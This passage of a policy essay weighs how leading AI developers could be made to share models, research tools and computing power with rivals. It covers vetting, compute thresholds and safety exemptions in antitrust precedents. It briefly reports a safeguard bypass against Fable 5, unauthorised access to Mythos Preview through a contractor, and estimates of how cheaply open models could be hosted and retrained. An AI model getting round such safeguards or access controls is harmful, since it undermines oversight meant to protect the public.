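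Evaluators with deeper access to a model are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. They also need time, and often get little. AISI and the safety organisation Apollo Research had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues point out that a special interface can provide some of the tools for deeper access without handing over the weights, so better oversight doesn't have to create more copies that could be stolen.

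Access for auditors and legislators, however deep, does not count toward any of the five tests of contestability. It can still protect competitors indirectly, since an auditor might discover that a provider was secretly giving rivals worse answers.

Anthropic gave Google, Microsoft and its other Project Glasswing partners Mythos Preview for defensive security work, so this was not competitive access in this sense. The newer Cyber Verification Program is also limited by default to work on an organisation's own systems. A company needs separate approval for each service it wants to offer customers. With approval, its staff may use Claude to test a customer's network and deliver a report, or it may sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

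A rival could therefore sell a security report or an automatic scanner based on Claude, but not a competing security assistant. Such access at best partly passes the test of whether a rival can build a competing product. The rival still pays Anthropic's price, can lose access at any time and gets no help with training a successor.

A legislature could go further and require the leader to give vetted rivals its AI research tools, with an explicit right to build on the results. If it also required white-box tools through a controlled interface, rivals could fine-tune the model and study how it works while the weights stayed with the leader. Together, these measures would let rivals build products and would partly equip them to train a successor. But vetting wouldn't stop these rivals from speeding up the race to build more dangerous systems.

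Giving rivals access to the model's internals would also expose some trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that grey-box data can reveal a model's size and design, and that evaluators who work for several developers may carry know-how between them. A safety audit would try to prevent these leaks, but they are part of how rivals catch up under a competition remedy, so a law would have to state whether recipients may use what they learn.

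The leader, however, could read the logs to learn its rivals' research plans. Anthropic is preparing an option for eligible organisations to keep such data in cloud storage that they control. An independent reviewer could read rivals' logs and tell the leader only about signs of dangerous use.

### Vetting errors

Vetting can admit the wrong people and reject the right ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 20 of them are criminals. If the checks catch 90% of the criminals and wrongly reject 5% of the honest applicants, they admit two criminals and reject 499 honest people. A stricter check that caught 95% of the criminals but rejected 20% of the honest applicants would keep out one more criminal and about 1,500 more honest people.

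Whether a stricter check is worthwhile depends on how much damage one criminal could do. One more criminal with a strong hacking model would join many others who already use open ones, so the stricter check might prevent less harm than the defenders it excludes would have. With a model that could help to start a pandemic, the harm from one wrongly approved user could outweigh all the benefits of wider access, so that programme should have a lower error rate.

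Providers also learn little from identity checks about what people will do after they are admitted. A security tester attacking a client's server with permission may send the same requests as someone attacking a stranger's. OpenAI says that before it can broaden access, it needs to know who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorised. A provider can verify a passport fairly easily, but it often has to rely on the customer's claim that the server's owner agreed to the test.

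### The Mythos Preview leak

Mythos Preview reached unapproved users on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes them as a handful of people in a private online forum. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), the group also guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

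The group used Mythos Preview regularly and reportedly still had access about two weeks later, though it hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of the access, which suggests its own monitoring may not have caught the group. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had found no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

The group reportedly got access through a supplier, so stricter vetting of the partner organisations would not have stopped them. A structured access scheme also needs to include vetting of contractors and monitoring for use by unapproved accounts. Still, Anthropic could cut off the group's access once it found out, which it couldn't have done if the weights had leaked.

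### When the gatekeeper picks the winners

A company with early access gains an advantage over its competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the Glasswing launch partners, sell security products, and smaller security firms outside the programme had to compete without Mythos Preview. Anthropic had a safety reason to start with companies whose software protects many customers, but doing so strengthened the largest sellers. Structured access can therefore reduce contestability in the industries that use AI, even if it slightly increases contestability among AI developers.

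When the government decides who gets access, politics can influence the choice as well. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained of "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Without published criteria or an appeal, a rejected company can't show that it met the standard, and an official can favour a friendly company without explaining why.

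OpenAI also objected to making the June arrangement permanent, because it kept the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI has an interest in selling to more customers, but its point about defenders is still valid. The 13-day delay probably did them little harm, but a six-month delay could do much more, since the chosen companies could use that time to win customers from those not chosen.

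Letting the executive choose all the users could also weaken protection against a coup, because the executive could leave out the auditors and opposition legislators who are supposed to keep it in check. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to use AI to seize power, and two White House offices made the request to restrict GPT-5.6.

Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign tiers. Developers can assign them quickly but without independent verification. Regulators can set thresholds that carry legal authority, but this approach is slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that publishes its criteria and the evidence it requires. Such a body could also publish how many applicants it accepts and refuses, by size and country, which would show whether small or foreign firms are refused unusually often.

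The body would need a different entry standard from Project Glasswing's. Glasswing's criterion, that an organisation's failure could affect 100 million people, is a reasonable way to choose who gets a short head start. If it became a permanent condition for using the best models, mainly companies that are already large would qualify. A law meant to help challengers would have to admit any company that passed the security checks, including one with no customers yet.

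## Sharing computing power

A challenger with no customers yet might pass every security check for a leading model and still lack the chips to train its own. Compute sharing would supply the chips but not the model, data or staff.

### Public clusters, reserved capacity and cloud duties

Public research clusters already exist. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. Its pilot supported more than 700 projects in two years, in fields such as protein prediction and disease monitoring, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026). Jamison (2026), in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*, reports that UC San Diego and UT Austin will jointly run its new operations centre. A separate $100 million programme will initially support ten regional hubs, as Bennet reported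 in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (2026). NSF describes the hubs as a way to widen access for researchers, students and educators, so companies that want to sell a rival model aren't the main audience.

A law could instead require the owners of the largest AI data centres to reserve part of their capacity for new entrants. Only one customer can use a chip at a time, so the leader loses whatever capacity the rival gains. If a leader has a million chips and a rival has 100,000, moving 50,000 chips from the leader to the rival cuts the leader's advantage from tenfold to about sixfold. However, owners who expect to give up capacity may build less of it.

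The third approach would require cloud companies to sell computing power to rivals on equal terms. Corrigan warns that incumbents can use their control of computing infrastructure to decide who succeeds and who fails, and lists more competition among compute providers as the first of three policy goals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips and also develop AI models.

Equal prices wouldn't be enough to give rivals equal access. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that some large companies design their own chips, and that their internal teams probably pay less for these and get them earlier. A rival that pays the same hourly price for chips that are half as fast pays twice as much for the same training run. The duty would therefore have to cover the type of chip, the waiting time and the fast connections that let thousands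 of chips work as one machine.

### How big the public programmes are

Training runs are usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations they take. Laws and proposals often set a threshold at 10^26 operations, which makes it a convenient benchmark. The table assumes that every chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an Nvidia H100's rated speed, though newer chips are faster.

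| Computing power | Chips | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest Nvidia-backed allocation in the US research resource | 32 | 250 years |
| One planned European gigafactory | About 100,000 | 29 days |
| Anthropic's October 2025 agreement with Google | Up to 1,000,000 | 3 days |

The American figure comes from TechNews, which reports that Nvidia's contribution gives researchers at least four of its DGX machines for at least a month. Each machine normally has eight chips. The European figure is the gigafactory size the European Commission gave when it announced the plan in 2025.

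The NSF hubs are small by the same measure. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the programme's whole $100 million would buy about 7 × 10^25 operations, less than a single run of 10^26, even with nothing spent on staff or buildings. California's public cluster, CalCompute, has no set size yet. The state's 2025 AI law, SB 53, set up a consortium to design it, with a report due by January 2027.

A gigafactory can train a frontier model only if one user has most of its chips for weeks. Dividing the chips equally among many applicants can leave none of them able to compete. If 100 start-ups shared a gigafactory this way, each would have 1,000 chips and would need nearly eight years to reach 10^26 operations.

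### How shared chips could still add misuse risk

An AI chip contains no knowledge of viruses or software flaws, so the uplift *u* in the formula for added harm stays at zero until the recipient adds a capable model. Training one takes months, and the host can stop the work during that time.

Even so, a recipient could train a new dangerous model. A general-purpose model would need far more computing time than a typical research grant provides, but specialised biology tools need much less. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, an advanced protein predictor, took only about 10^20 operations, which the 32-chip research allocation could perform in a little over two hours. Anyone could rent chips to do the same for about $140, so sharing adds little risk here. For most people, the main obstacles to building such a tool are data and expertise.

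The other danger is that a recipient could run or alter a large open-weight model that few people could otherwise host. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that hardware requirements limit misuse of the largest open models mainly to well-resourced attackers. Shared chips would weaken that barrier.

Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, has weights that take up about 1.4 terabytes in compressed form. They don't fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but 32 such chips have 2.56 terabytes in total, enough for the weights and the model's working memory. So someone allocated 32 chips, who would need 250 years to train a frontier-scale model, could start running Kimi K3 as soon as it finished downloading. Renting the same chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $46,000 a month, which a successful ransomware gang can afford but most individuals can't.

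Such a grant could also be enough to retrain the model. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight the model uses on each token. If Kimi K3 used 50 billion of its weights at a time, retraining it on 100 million tokens would take 3 × 10^19 operations, or about 40 minutes on 32 chips. Real jobs run less efficiently, and retraining needs extra memory unless the user changes only a small set of added weights. A rule that covers only runs above 10^26 operations would not apply to this one, because that threshold is more than three million times higher.

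The added risk depends on how many people get such an allocation and how carefully the host chooses them. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 intends serious harm and has no other way to host the model. Among 700 research projects, the expected number of such people is 0.07. If a programme gave the same chips to 100,000 start-ups and individuals with no checks, the expected number would be ten. Publishing a new model's weights could give millions of people access to it. Many would-be attackers could also use an open model through a commercial host without any grant, so having their own chips would mainly give them privacy and the freedom to alter the model.

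### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

Training gets cheaper every year, which might seem to make shared computing power unnecessary. Pilz and colleagues explain why this alone doesn't let followers catch up. They describe a model's performance *p* as the result of two conversions:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money spent on training, *f*ₕ converts money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve the first conversion and research improves the second. The paper cites estimates that the number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while better methods halved the operations needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together these rates cut the cost of reaching that accuracy about 3.6-fold a year. This fits its example of an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017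 and $5 in 2021.

As the cost of a given level of performance falls, more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Every developer, including the leader, also gets more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. A capability therefore spreads from large investors to smaller companies and eventually to individuals, while the large investors develop the next one.

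Suppose the leader spends $100 million on a training run and a follower spends $8 million. If training costs fall 3.6-fold each year, the follower can match the leader's current model in about two years. By then the leader's $100 million buys a run that would cost about $1.3 billion today, and the follower is still two years behind.

A grant of computing power that raised the follower's budget to $32 million would cut the lag to about 11 months. This large improvement would last only if the grant grew with the leader's spending. Pilz and colleagues report that large investors doubled their spending on training about every two years. If the leader doubled its spending again and the follower stayed at $32 million, the lag would rise to about 17 months after two years.

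These figures overstate how well the follower does, because they rest on the assumption that it learns every new method as soon as the leader does. OpenAI described the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observe that new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, details leak, or someone else has the same idea.

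Developers with small clusters may also benefit less from the methods they do know. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. His example, which uses invented numbers, is a technique that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. If many improvements work this way, ten clusters of 1,000 chips are worth less to a challenger than one cluster of 10,000. Ten regional hubs make sense for spreading scientific opportunity around a country, but a programme meant to challenge the leader should concentrate its chips.

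Followers catch up on tasks where better performance stops being useful. Computer programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further gains hardly matter. Shared chips could let many companies reach a similar ceiling in tasks such as sorting invoices. But AI research has no obvious ceiling, and in contests such as financial trading, even a small lead can be worth most of the profit.

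### What the host can check

A data centre owner can ask who a customer is, who controls the company and where the money comes from, much as a bank does. The owner can also see how many chips the customer uses, for how long, and how much data passes between them. That is usually enough to distinguish a large training run from ordinary web hosting.

A company that hosts computing power normally can't read its customers' data, and businesses wouldn't accept it if it could. From outside, training a model to design vaccines may look the same as training one to attack power grids. Hosts therefore know less about misuse than an API provider, which sees every request. Small allocations won't set off alarms based on chip use, so knowing the customer matters more than monitoring the chips, for example by having a university answer for its researchers.

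Large customers could face an audit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures. The proposal aims to slow dangerous research, but the same records could show whether a recipient of shared chips uses them for its stated purpose. The proposal's website (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a database that lists each workload's chip-hours and details such as the user, chip type, model and data.

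They concede that a company under pressure could cheat the basic version, but think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. At a company with a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. At a start-up with 1,000 chips, it is 60 chips, so auditing works better on the recipients of shared computing power than on the leader. Some of the reporting has begun voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates its computing power and promises outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

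A host can also cut a customer off within minutes, but it can't recall a model the customer has already trained and copied elsewhere. Checks before and during training are therefore much more useful than checks afterwards.

### Whether 10^26 operations is the right threshold

A rule requiring hosts to report large training runs must define "large". According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. A host that reported only runs above 10^26 operations would have missed most of that year's models from one of the leading developers.

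Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that the threshold alone would miss some capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. McCandlish expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

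David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would impose costs on smaller developers and favour better-funded ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher. His objection is serious if crossing the threshold means months of mandatory testing, but weak if the host only has to file a report. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million in chip time at $2 per chip-hour, so the paperwork would be a tiny part of the budget.

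The disclosure alarmed people who hope to control AI by monitoring large clusters. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training and worries that unmonitored clusters may already be big enough to be dangerous. A commenter points out that the figure applies only to "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more. The commenter supposes that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are three times as efficient, in which case matching Fable 5 would still take 10^26 operations.

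Even if that guess is right, the threshold will soon be too high. If better methods keep halving the operations needed every nine months, as they did in image recognition, an equally capable model will need only 10^25 operations in about two and a half years. Lowering the threshold tenfold would work for about that long. The regulator would then have to lower it again, and each reduction would make the rule apply to more small companies.

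Developers can also start from somebody else's model. If a company downloads an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and trains it for another 2 × 10^25, the total exceeds 10^26, but the host sees only the last part. A customer could also split a training run into stages and move the weights from one host to the next. The count should therefore include the operations already used to train the starting weights, a figure the customer would have to declare.

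Other single measures have similar problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic prefers to test what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributed to its development. A data-centre owner can't run those tests but can count operations, so a threshold is still a reasonable way to decide which customers an expert evaluator should visit.

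### What a rival could do with shared chips

A public research cluster does little to meet the five tests of contestability if its rules limit it to science and teaching. Reserving computing capacity for rivals, or requiring cloud companies to supply it to them, could do much more. A rival with this access can modify its own model freely. It can build a competing product once it has a good enough model, and a permissively licensed open-weight model could give it one on the first day. It sets its own prices, though the chip owner's charges limit how low they can go.

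Unlike API access or ordinary structured access, shared chips also let a rival train a successor without the leading developer's permission. But the rival still needs data, people and unpublished methods. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2022 forecast that developers could exhaust the supply of high-quality text by 2026, and the practice tasks that now drive much of the progress are expensive to make. They also note that getting thousands of chips to train one model efficiently is a hard engineering problem, and that the largest companies attract many of the researchers who can solve it. A start-up with ten engineers that suddenly received 50,000 chips would probably waste much of their capacity. Shared computing power therefore helps an established second-rank developer more than a newcomer.

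Whether a rival can survive being cut off by its host depends on how many hosts there are. The rival owns the weights it has trained, so if a second host has suitable spare chips, the rival can copy its weights there and keep serving its customers.

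## Safety exemptions and whether they protect incumbents

A law that makes developers share models or research tools is riskier than one that makes data-centre owners share chips, because chips can be shared without handing over dangerous knowledge. It therefore needs a safety exemption, or a court might have to order the release of a model that can hack power companies. But if the exemption is too broad, a leading developer could call almost any valuable model dangerous and keep it.

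The developer would sometimes be right that a model is too dangerous to share. It may have tested the model for months, while the regulator and the developer's rivals have never used it. But the developer also profits from refusing to share it, so it has both the best evidence about the danger and the strongest motive to exaggerate it.

Lawyers are only starting to work on this problem for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* describes a project on when national security should determine what a court orders an AI lab to do. Security questions also arose under three older sharing duties, and each duty divided the decision differently among the firm, its rivals and the government.

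### The Microsoft judgment of 2002

Microsoft settled an American antitrust case over its Windows monopoly by agreeing to share technical information. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) required it to disclose the Windows interfaces that its own add-on programs, such as its web browser, used, and to license the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with Microsoft's servers.

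The judgment excused Microsoft from disclosing anything that "would compromise the security of a particular installation or group of installations" of anti-virus, encryption, authentication and similar systems. Its examples included keys and authorisation tokens. Microsoft could therefore withhold the keys to a particular installation, but it still had to explain how that type of system worked.

The first draft was much broader. The Register (2001) quoted a version that lacked the words about particular installations, and so excused Microsoft from any disclosure that would compromise the security of such systems in general. Nearly every program that connects to a server has to authenticate its users, so Microsoft could have used the draft to withhold many of the protocols its rivals needed.

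Microsoft also had some control over who received security-related information. It could require a licensee to have no history of piracy, show a reasonable business need, and meet "reasonable, objective standards established by Microsoft" for business viability. The licensee also had to pay for testing by a third party that Microsoft approved. eWeek's *Microsoft Gets Away With One* objected that a small competitor might need the information to become viable. The objection applies only to the security-related interfaces, as the article concedes, but those were hard to avoid.

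The exemption let Microsoft decide initially what to withhold, without first proving a danger. Only the federal and state governments that had brought the case could enforce the judgment, so a rival that disagreed with a refusal had to persuade them to act. Those governments could inspect Microsoft's source code and question its staff, with help from a committee of three independent software experts.

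The court later extended parts of the judgment to May 2011, mainly because Microsoft took years to produce usable documentation of its protocols. The security clause had little to do with the delay. A firm can delay its rivals through poor documentation even when its security exemption is narrow.

The clause could be narrow because the keys were separate from the information that rivals needed. A company could build a server that worked with Windows without knowing anyone's password. An AI developer can't divide a model's weights this way, because the same weights let the model repair programs and break into them.

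### Apple and the integrity clause

Article 6(7) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest online platforms, which the act calls gatekeepers, to give other companies free access to the operating-system features that the gatekeepers' own products use. For example, another company's smartwatch should be able to show iPhone notifications as well as an Apple Watch does.

Gatekeepers may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of their systems, provided that the measures are "duly justified by the gatekeeper". This puts the burden of proof on the firm. The European Commission, which enforces the law, read the clause strictly in its March 2025 decisions on Apple. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission noted that legislators had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as separate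 justifications. It also ruled that a gatekeeper can't refuse other companies just because it doesn't trust them, since outsiders can't verify trust.

Apple had warned more broadly in a December 2024 paper that companies could "weaponize interoperability" to reach sensitive data, and gave 15 requests from Meta as an example (Apple, 2024). After the March decisions, it asked the Commission to waive several of the duties, partly for security and data protection reasons. heise's *Apple fails with DMA emergency brake* reports that the Commission refused in August 2025 and called Apple's arguments "generic and hypothetical".

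The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* sets out the procedure for features that the Commission has not dealt with specifically. A developer must send Apple a request, and Apple has 20 working days to decide whether the request is eligible. Apple must explain any refusal to the developer and the Commission. The developer then has 15 working days to appeal to a review board inside Apple, which has 30 working days to answer. After that, an independent expert can try to settle the dispute within three months, but the result binds Apple only if Apple agrees to it.

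Those steps can take about six months in total, which may be tolerable for headphones. But open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by about five to seven months in 2026, so a dispute over an AI model could last until the model was no longer worth having.

The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Apple keeps challenging its interoperability obligations under the DMA* (2026) tallies how Apple had handled requests since May 2025. The foundation campaigns for open platforms and took the figures from Apple's own tracker.

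| Status on 22 March 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Still open | 13 |
| Closed, details confidential | 27 |
| Refused on technical grounds | 10 |
| Refused as out of scope or invalid | 3 |
| Closed because Apple said a solution already existed | 2 |
| Closed publicly, reason not given in FSFE's summary | 1 |
| Total | 56 |

FSFE reports that none of the 56 requests had produced a new solution. The count was early, since Apple may take up to 24 months to build something it has agreed to, and outsiders can't check the confidential cases. But the public refusals are informative because FSFE's summary lists none on security grounds. One developer asked for just-in-time compilation, which speeds up a program by translating its code while it runs. Apple's Safari browser uses it, but Apple answered that just-in-time compilation outside browsers was not a feature that iOS controlled.

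A strict integrity clause therefore did not get these developers access. Apple could refuse by disputing what the duty covered, and an AI developer could do the same by arguing that its best research tool is not a "model". A sharing law needs both a narrow exemption and precise definitions of what firms must share.

The duty has survived so far. On 8 July 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its gatekeeper status. FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026) notes that the court did not rule on the substance of Article 6(7). Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court Rejects Apple’s Appeal on its Designation Decision* explains that the court held Apple couldn't challenge the article in a case about its status. Apple had separately appealed the March 2025 requirements, which it called "deeply flawed" and a threat to users' security, according to MacRumors' *Apple Appeals EU Digital Markets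 Act Interoperability Rules* (2025).

Apple can also keep a feature from everyone in Europe. It blamed the DMA when its Siri AI service was late there. The Commission replied in June 2026 that it had refused Apple an 18-month exemption because Apple had not found a way to share that met EU privacy and security standards (Crofts and Boyce, 2026, *EU rejects Apple demand for 18-month rule waiver for Siri AI*). A firm that withholds a feature like this gains no advantage over rivals from it, but customers lose it too. An AI developer could go further and keep its best model for internal research, which would still help it extend its lead.

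### A looser rule for AI assistants

The European Commission became more cautious when the companies asking for access made AI agents. On 16 July 2026 it told Google how to open 11 Android features to assistants that compete with Gemini. For five of them, Google may first require rivals to meet privacy, security and integrity standards. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists these five as operating other apps on the screen, performing tasks inside apps, changing system settings, reading data that apps store on the phone, and making suggestions based on what the user is doing.

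An assistant with these powers could send emails or order goods, so a malicious one could do more damage than a bad pair of headphones. The same powers also make an assistant useful. Wolters Kluwer points out that the five features are almost exactly those with the greatest competitive value, and that a rival can't match Gemini until it gets a certificate.

The conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and Google may not add commercial ones. Google must publish final terms and start taking applications by 1 May 2027, and each assessment must finish within four weeks. Independent certifiers will share the work with Google. But Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals, according to Wolters Kluwer. Google can also suspend a certified assistant when it has "a consistent body of evidence" of serious and immediate harm to users.

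Some of the standards are hard to test, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened" against the main risks of AI agents. Google will have to interpret that phrase when it applies the standard to its competitors. Wolters Kluwer sees a contradiction between this discretion and the Apple decision, which said that gatekeepers must not choose who benefits. It thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than connected devices. If so, more capable AI will increase the pressure to return discretion to the incumbent.

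### Qualified competitors in the Google search case

After finding that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, an American court ordered it to share parts of its search index and some user data, and to supply search results and advertisements. Only a "qualified competitor" can receive them, and the government decides which companies qualify. Under the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), such a company must meet data-security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete.

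The order matters for forced diffusion because it covers AI companies whose products answer a wide range of questions. The judge named OpenAI among the companies that should easily stay qualified. But the order requires Google to share data and search services, not its model weights.

The recipient has to show that it meets the standards. The federal and state governments that sued Google decide whether it does, after consulting a technical committee. Google wanted the court to decide, but lost. It did win a rule that every recipient must requalify each year, having argued that a company might get the data, drop its plan to compete and misuse the data. The governments called an annual check "unnecessary red tape" and proposed audits instead. The judge preferred the annual check because an audit tends to find misuse after the harm has happened.

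Google also argued, in the headings of its brief, that letting recipients sell or share the data would violate users' privacy and security (Google (2025)). The argument served Google's commercial interests, but it could still be right, because the data came from people who had not chosen to give it to a second company.

Checking recipients makes sense for this remedy because the danger depends mostly on what they do with the data. The national-security condition is more troubling because a foreign rival could find it very hard to prove that it poses no risk, and officials could reject it for political reasons. The arrangement prevents the incumbent from choosing its competitors, but it leaves that choice to a government that may favour some firms over others.

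Google appealed in January 2026. In April, KGI's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026), from a research institute at Georgetown University, advised on how to design the committee that will help judge applicants. The judgment is therefore better evidence of how a court can word such conditions than of how they work.

### Who gains when governments restrict AI

People who think safety rules protect incumbents are usually thinking of restrictions on open models. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other American companies published a letter urging the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reports that the letter followed speculation that the Trump administration might restrict such models.

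The economic argument is sound. If the government banned open-weight models, companies that sell closed ones would lose their cheapest competitors. But the signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when many companies can run one. The letter is good evidence that large companies expect safety rules to move money between them, but it isn't evidence about whether the dangers are real.

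Developers who ask for regulation face a related charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, who had also attacked Anthropic's proposed threshold for training runs, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

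Fixed costs are the best reason to take seriously the charge that safety exemptions protect incumbents. If every developer had to run a $10 million testing programme, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $20 million would spend half. A law can avoid much of this disparity by applying only to the most capable models or by paying for small firms' tests. Amodei's plan also included a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one. This would hold back whichever company was in front, so the plan deserves less suspicion than one whose costs fall mainly on its author's rivals.

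Developers could also protect themselves by agreeing to hold back together. Leaders of several AI companies publicly supported a slowdown in September 2026. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

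The lawsuit's claims are still allegations, and public support for the same idea doesn't prove that anyone made a deal. American antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that benefits them, but it doesn't protect a private agreement to delay products. If the leading developers met to decide which capabilities were too dangerous to share under a safety exemption, each would know that the others would not undercut it. Each developer should therefore apply to the regulator separately for an exemption, and the regulator can pass on any warning that others need.

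### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 a security measure hurt a leading developer. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave three federal bodies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and told them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Cooperation was to be voluntary. The order disclaimed any authority to require developers to get a licence before releasing a model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

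In a letter ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic alone, which led the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied partly on its power to control emerging technologies and partly on rules against helping foreign military intelligence. The department treated use of a model over the network as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. A bill to give it power over remote use was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

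The concern seems to have started with Amazon. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says Amazon researchers had reported a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon develops its own models, but it has also invested heavily in Anthropic, so its commercial motive is unclear. Under a law with a safety exemption, the government would still need a way to handle competitors' warnings, which may be both accurate and self-interested.

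Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

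The episode shows that security powers do not always favour the leader. Anthropic could not offer Mythos 5 to any customer for two weeks, or Fable 5 until 1 July, while competing models stayed on sale. But Anthropic's customers could turn to OpenAI, another incumbent, so the directive probably did little to help small challengers. Because the government chose what to withhold, the episode is also weak evidence of how a firm would behave if it could make that choice itself.

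The directive shows what can go wrong when officials decide without published rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. The Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, so some people suspected that the government had singled the company out, and nobody outside the government could check whether it had.

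Such a directive could also suspend a duty to share. The Microsoft judgment excused the company from disclosing anything that a government agency lawfully told it to withhold. If a law on AI copied that clause, a developer with friends in government could ask for an order forbidding it to share, then tell its rivals it had no choice. These orders need published reasons, a time limit and a right of appeal, as a firm's own refusal does.

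### Drafting an exemption

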